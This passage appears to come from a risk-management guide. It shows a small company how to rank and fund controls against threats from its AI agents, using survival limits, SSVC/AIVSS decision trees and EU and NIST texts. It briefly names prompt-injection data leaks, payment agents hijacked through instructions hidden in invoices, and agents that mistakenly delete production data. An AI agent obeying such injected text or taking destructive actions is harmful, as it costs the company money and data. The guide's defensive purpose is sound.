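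A company can justify its survival limit from its accounts, so the limit need not be arbitrary, but it will never be exact because insurers may refuse to pay and lenders may withdraw. The company should therefore test other limits. In the example, every limit from $10 million to just under $100 million removes only cascading failure from the main list. At $5 million, the company would also have to decide separately about compromised third-party tools. Above $100 million, cascading failure would return to the main list, but the company would still do best to buy the same controls.

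A survival limit also needs a minimum probability, because someone can imagine a ruinous accident for almost any agent. The company might apply the limit only to losses that could plausibly occur more often than once in 10,000 years. The limit would still cover the $100 million cascade if cascades were ten times rarer than assumed, because it would then happen once in 6,250 years.

### Choosing controls for the other threats

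With the agents unlinked, the other five threats cost an expected $1.38 million a year. The best set of controls within the company's $200,000 budget combines the cheap ones against runaway spending, mistaken deletion and payment fraud with narrower permissions. It costs $160,000 and cuts expected losses by about $766,000 a year, less than the package's earlier total because there are no longer any cascades to prevent. Replacing narrower permissions with the control against compromised tools would lower the cost to $140,000 and the reduction in losses to $709,000. That would be the better choice if narrower permissions blocked more than about $37,000 worth of useful agent work a year.

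The next table shows how stable the order of the threats is. In its middle column, any one frequency may be up to three times too high or too low, except for runaway spending, whose frequency the company knows to within 10% from its bills.

| Threat | Rank by expected loss | Range of ranks with one frequency changed | Rank by largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak through prompt injection | 1 | 1–4 | 3 |
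| Compromised third-party tool | 2 | 1–5 | 1 |
| Runaway spending by a looping agent | 3 | 2–4 | 5 |
| Mistaken deletion of production data | 4 | 1–5 | 2 |
| Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 5 | 2–5 | 4 |

Data leaks, compromised tools and mistaken deletion could each come first, so the company should report them as tied. An exact order would imply knowledge the company does not have. If managers disagree about how to weigh average losses against extreme ones, the company can use SMAA to see how much their disagreement affects the ranking.

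The best purchases change less than the ranking does. The three cheap controls stay in the best set under every change in frequency in the table. The company would also buy them if it worked down the list by largest loss and bought the best single control for each threat. Only the fourth purchase is in doubt. The control against compromised tools removes more loss than narrower permissions do if data leaks happen about once a year instead of twice, or if tool compromises happen about once in four and a half years instead of once in eight. The expert's range for data leaks, 0.5 to 5 a year, includes both leak rates, so the company could buy the three cheap controls now, for $40,000, and work on the leak estimate before choosing the fourth.

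A risk matrix can still help present these results if its axes show events per year and dollars. Drawing each threat as a bar that covers its range makes the overlaps visible. The company should not multiply or average the category numbers, because they show only order. OWASP similarly tells users not to average AIVSS scores across findings.

### A report to the board

With these figures, the report could say:

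> Management asks the board to decide whether the company's agents may pass work to one another. If they may, there is roughly a 1 in 900 chance each year of a failure costing $100 million, even with narrower permissions, and the company could survive a loss of up to about $50 million. The true chance could be ten times higher or lower. Management recommends keeping the agents separate and accepting that some work will take longer. The five other threats cost an expected $1.4 million a year. Management recommends spending $160,000 a year on four controls, which should prevent about $770,000 of those losses. Three of the controls are worth buying under every estimate tested. The fourth, narrower permissions, is less certain, because protection against compromised tools would be slightly better if data leaks happened once a year instead of twice. The evidence does not show whether data leaks,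 compromised tools or mistaken deletion is the most serious of the five threats. Management will repeat this analysis within 12 months, or before any agent gains a new tool, permission or link to another agent.

The report contains no ranked list. A board member who wants one can use the table of ranges instead, which also shows why a single ranking would be misleading.

### When an agent changes

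One change to an agent can make a ranking outdated. In the example, an ordinary payment fraud costs $50,000 because the attacker makes ten payments of $5,000 before anyone notices. If the company raises the payment limit to $50,000 and every fraud becomes ten times as expensive, the expected loss from payment fraud rises from $114,000 to $1.14 million a year. Payment fraud then moves from last place to first, even though attacks are no more frequent.

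OWASP recommends a new AIVSS assessment after material changes such as new agents, tools, models, memory stores or external connections. It also advises looking at interactions, because agents and tools can together create risks that none of them has alone. New attack techniques are another reason to reassess, and outside evidence about software flaws changes every day. Hellsten and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 677 flaws a day received a new EPSS score, with increases more than three times as common as decreases.

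OWASP proposes two bodies to oversee this work, a senior governance board and a committee that classifies each agent system as high, moderate or low risk. A company with 20 employees cannot staff both. It could instead add a question to its change request form about whether the change gives an agent a new tool, permission, memory or link. If it does, someone outside the team that runs the agent updates the affected estimates before the change takes effect. This usually means revising one or two rows, not repeating the whole analysis.

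### A decision tree instead of a score

Some decisions cannot wait for estimates. SSVC replaces the score with a decision tree. The analyst chooses from fixed answers to a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues proposed the method in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (2019) to avoid some problems with CVSS, and invited others to test it. Researchers have compared it with CVSS and other systems on software flaws. *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, from CERT/CC, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has four questions for organizations that run software: whether attackers already exploit a flaw, how exposed the system is, how useful the flaw is to an attacker, and how much it could harm people or the organization's mission.

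The answers lead to one of four priorities, which CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* defines by how soon to act. "Defer" means taking no action at present, and "scheduled" means doing the work as part of the normal routine. "Out-of-cycle" means acting sooner than usual, possibly with extra resources. "Immediate" means using every available resource, even if normal operations have to stop. The method accepts ties, so the company may handle threats with the same priority in any order.

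CERT/CC's *AIVSS* is an unfinished draft of a tree for AI agents. OWASP is also basing its planned decision trees on SSVC. The draft tree asks three questions, with three possible answers each:

- Exploitation: is there no known exploit, a public method, or active use by attackers?
- Agent level: is the agent a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with significant autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy?
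- Systemic impact: would the damage be contained, significant, or critical, meaning a threat to the survival of the organization, public safety or critical infrastructure?

Payment fraud through a hijacked agent shows how the tree works. Hiding instructions in an invoice is a well-known way to attack an agent, so the answer for exploitation is that a public method exists. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* provides a smaller tree for the agent level. The payment agent is a specialist because it can act on its own within limits, uses selected information from other systems, and behaves in ways that people can only partly verify. The impact is significant because a fraud of $50,000 to $500,000 would affect a major business function without threatening the company's survival. These answers give the threat a priority of "out-of-cycle", which would rise to "immediate" if criminals were already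 using the attack.

The tree also shows how to lower the priority. The threat would become "scheduled" if the agent were a copilot. For the agent to count as one, the company would need to require human approval for every payment and keep logs good enough to trace and check each action. Approval alone is not enough, because an agent with little power to act still counts as a specialist if it is connected to other systems and people can only partly verify its behavior.

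A decision tree is often better than a numerical score for approving an urgent change. The analyst does not have to invent a frequency, a colleague can dispute one answer without redoing the calculation, and the result is an action. A tree also works well when a team has many threats to sort and little time for each. It is less suitable for allocating a budget, because its labels can't be added up and the draft tree leaves out the cost of controls.

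The draft tree has some of the same weaknesses as the scores. Of its 27 combinations of answers, 19 lead to "out-of-cycle" or "immediate" and only one leads to "defer", so a company could easily end up with too many threats marked urgent. The exploitation question is also written for threats that involve an attacker. A specialist agent that loops and wastes $6,000 at a time gets "scheduled" because there is no exploit and the damage is contained, even though the problem occurs about once a week and costs $5,000 a year to control.

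A company can fix this by adding a question about whether the problem has already happened there. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* allows new questions but advises against changing existing ones, so that different teams can still compare their decisions. It also suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too big once it reaches 60 combinations. A new question would bring the draft tree to 54 combinations if it had two answers, or 81 if it had three.

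### What official texts ask for

The most detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter covers only developers of the most advanced models, which its chairs expected to mean about 5 to 15 companies. A company that only runs agents has no duties under the chapter but can still use parts of it.

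Developers who sign the code must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. They may express the result as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words. The code therefore leaves the aggregation rule open, and developers may even report a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high".

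The code is stricter about what counts as acceptable. Developers must define and justify their criteria, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and apply the criteria to each risk and to the overall risk. They may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Most of these criteria are capability thresholds rather than limits on financial loss, but they serve the same purpose as a survival limit because a developer cannot offset an unacceptable risk with a good result elsewhere. Developers must also describe foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification. The sample board report does this by explaining what would change the fourth purchase.

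NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary US guide, is less specific. It recommends that organizations prioritize risks by their impact, their likelihood and the resources or methods available to treat them, so tractability counts as well as size. It does not provide a formula or specify how much risk is tolerable. ISO 31010, an international standard on risk assessment techniques, describes several dozen methods, including matrices, expected shortfall, cost-benefit analysis and multi-criteria analysis, and leaves the choice to the organization.

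To defend a ranking, a company therefore has to justify the aggregation rule it used, not just say that it followed one of these texts, since it could have followed the same text and obtained a different order.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the scores

The most serious objection to comparing several rules is that it lets a manager pick whichever one gives a convenient answer. Trying more rules makes this easier, and the manager may not notice doing it, because a rule that confirms an existing belief tends to look sensible. People can also work backward from an answer openly and with good intentions, as OWASP did when it adjusted its agent scores in AIVSS 0.5 to fit a ranking it had already chosen.

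The remedy is to commit to a rule in writing before anyone sees the scores. A single page is enough to state the decision, the survival limit, the budget, the rule for choosing controls, the other rules that will serve as checks, and how close two threats must be to count as tied. The chosen rule then determines the recommendation. The checks show how much the recommendation depends on that choice, but a manager cannot replace the rule just because a check gives an answer they prefer.

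SSVC similarly requires a team to decide in advance which action follows from each combination of answers. According to CERT/CC, two teams may legitimately give the same situation different priorities because they tolerate different amounts of risk, provided that each documents its choice and applies it consistently. CERT/CC also advises dating every decision and recording the SSVC version used. The European code likewise requires developers to confirm their risk framework, including the acceptance criteria, at least two weeks before placing a model on the market, and to record later changes with a reason, a version number and a date.

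Committing to a rule in advance doesn't fully prevent manipulation, because managers who already know roughly how the threats compare can choose a rule that favors the result they want, or skew the estimates instead. To make this harder, the people who choose the rule should not be the ones who provide the estimates, and neither group should own the budget for a particular control. In a company too small to separate these roles, staff could instead test the candidate rules on invented threats and settle on one before they estimate anything about their own agents.

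If the company discovers that its rule is bad, for example because it ranks a harmless flaw above a ruinous one, it should change the rule. It should then report the results under both rules and explain what was wrong with the old one, giving a reason that would still apply if the threats had ranked differently.
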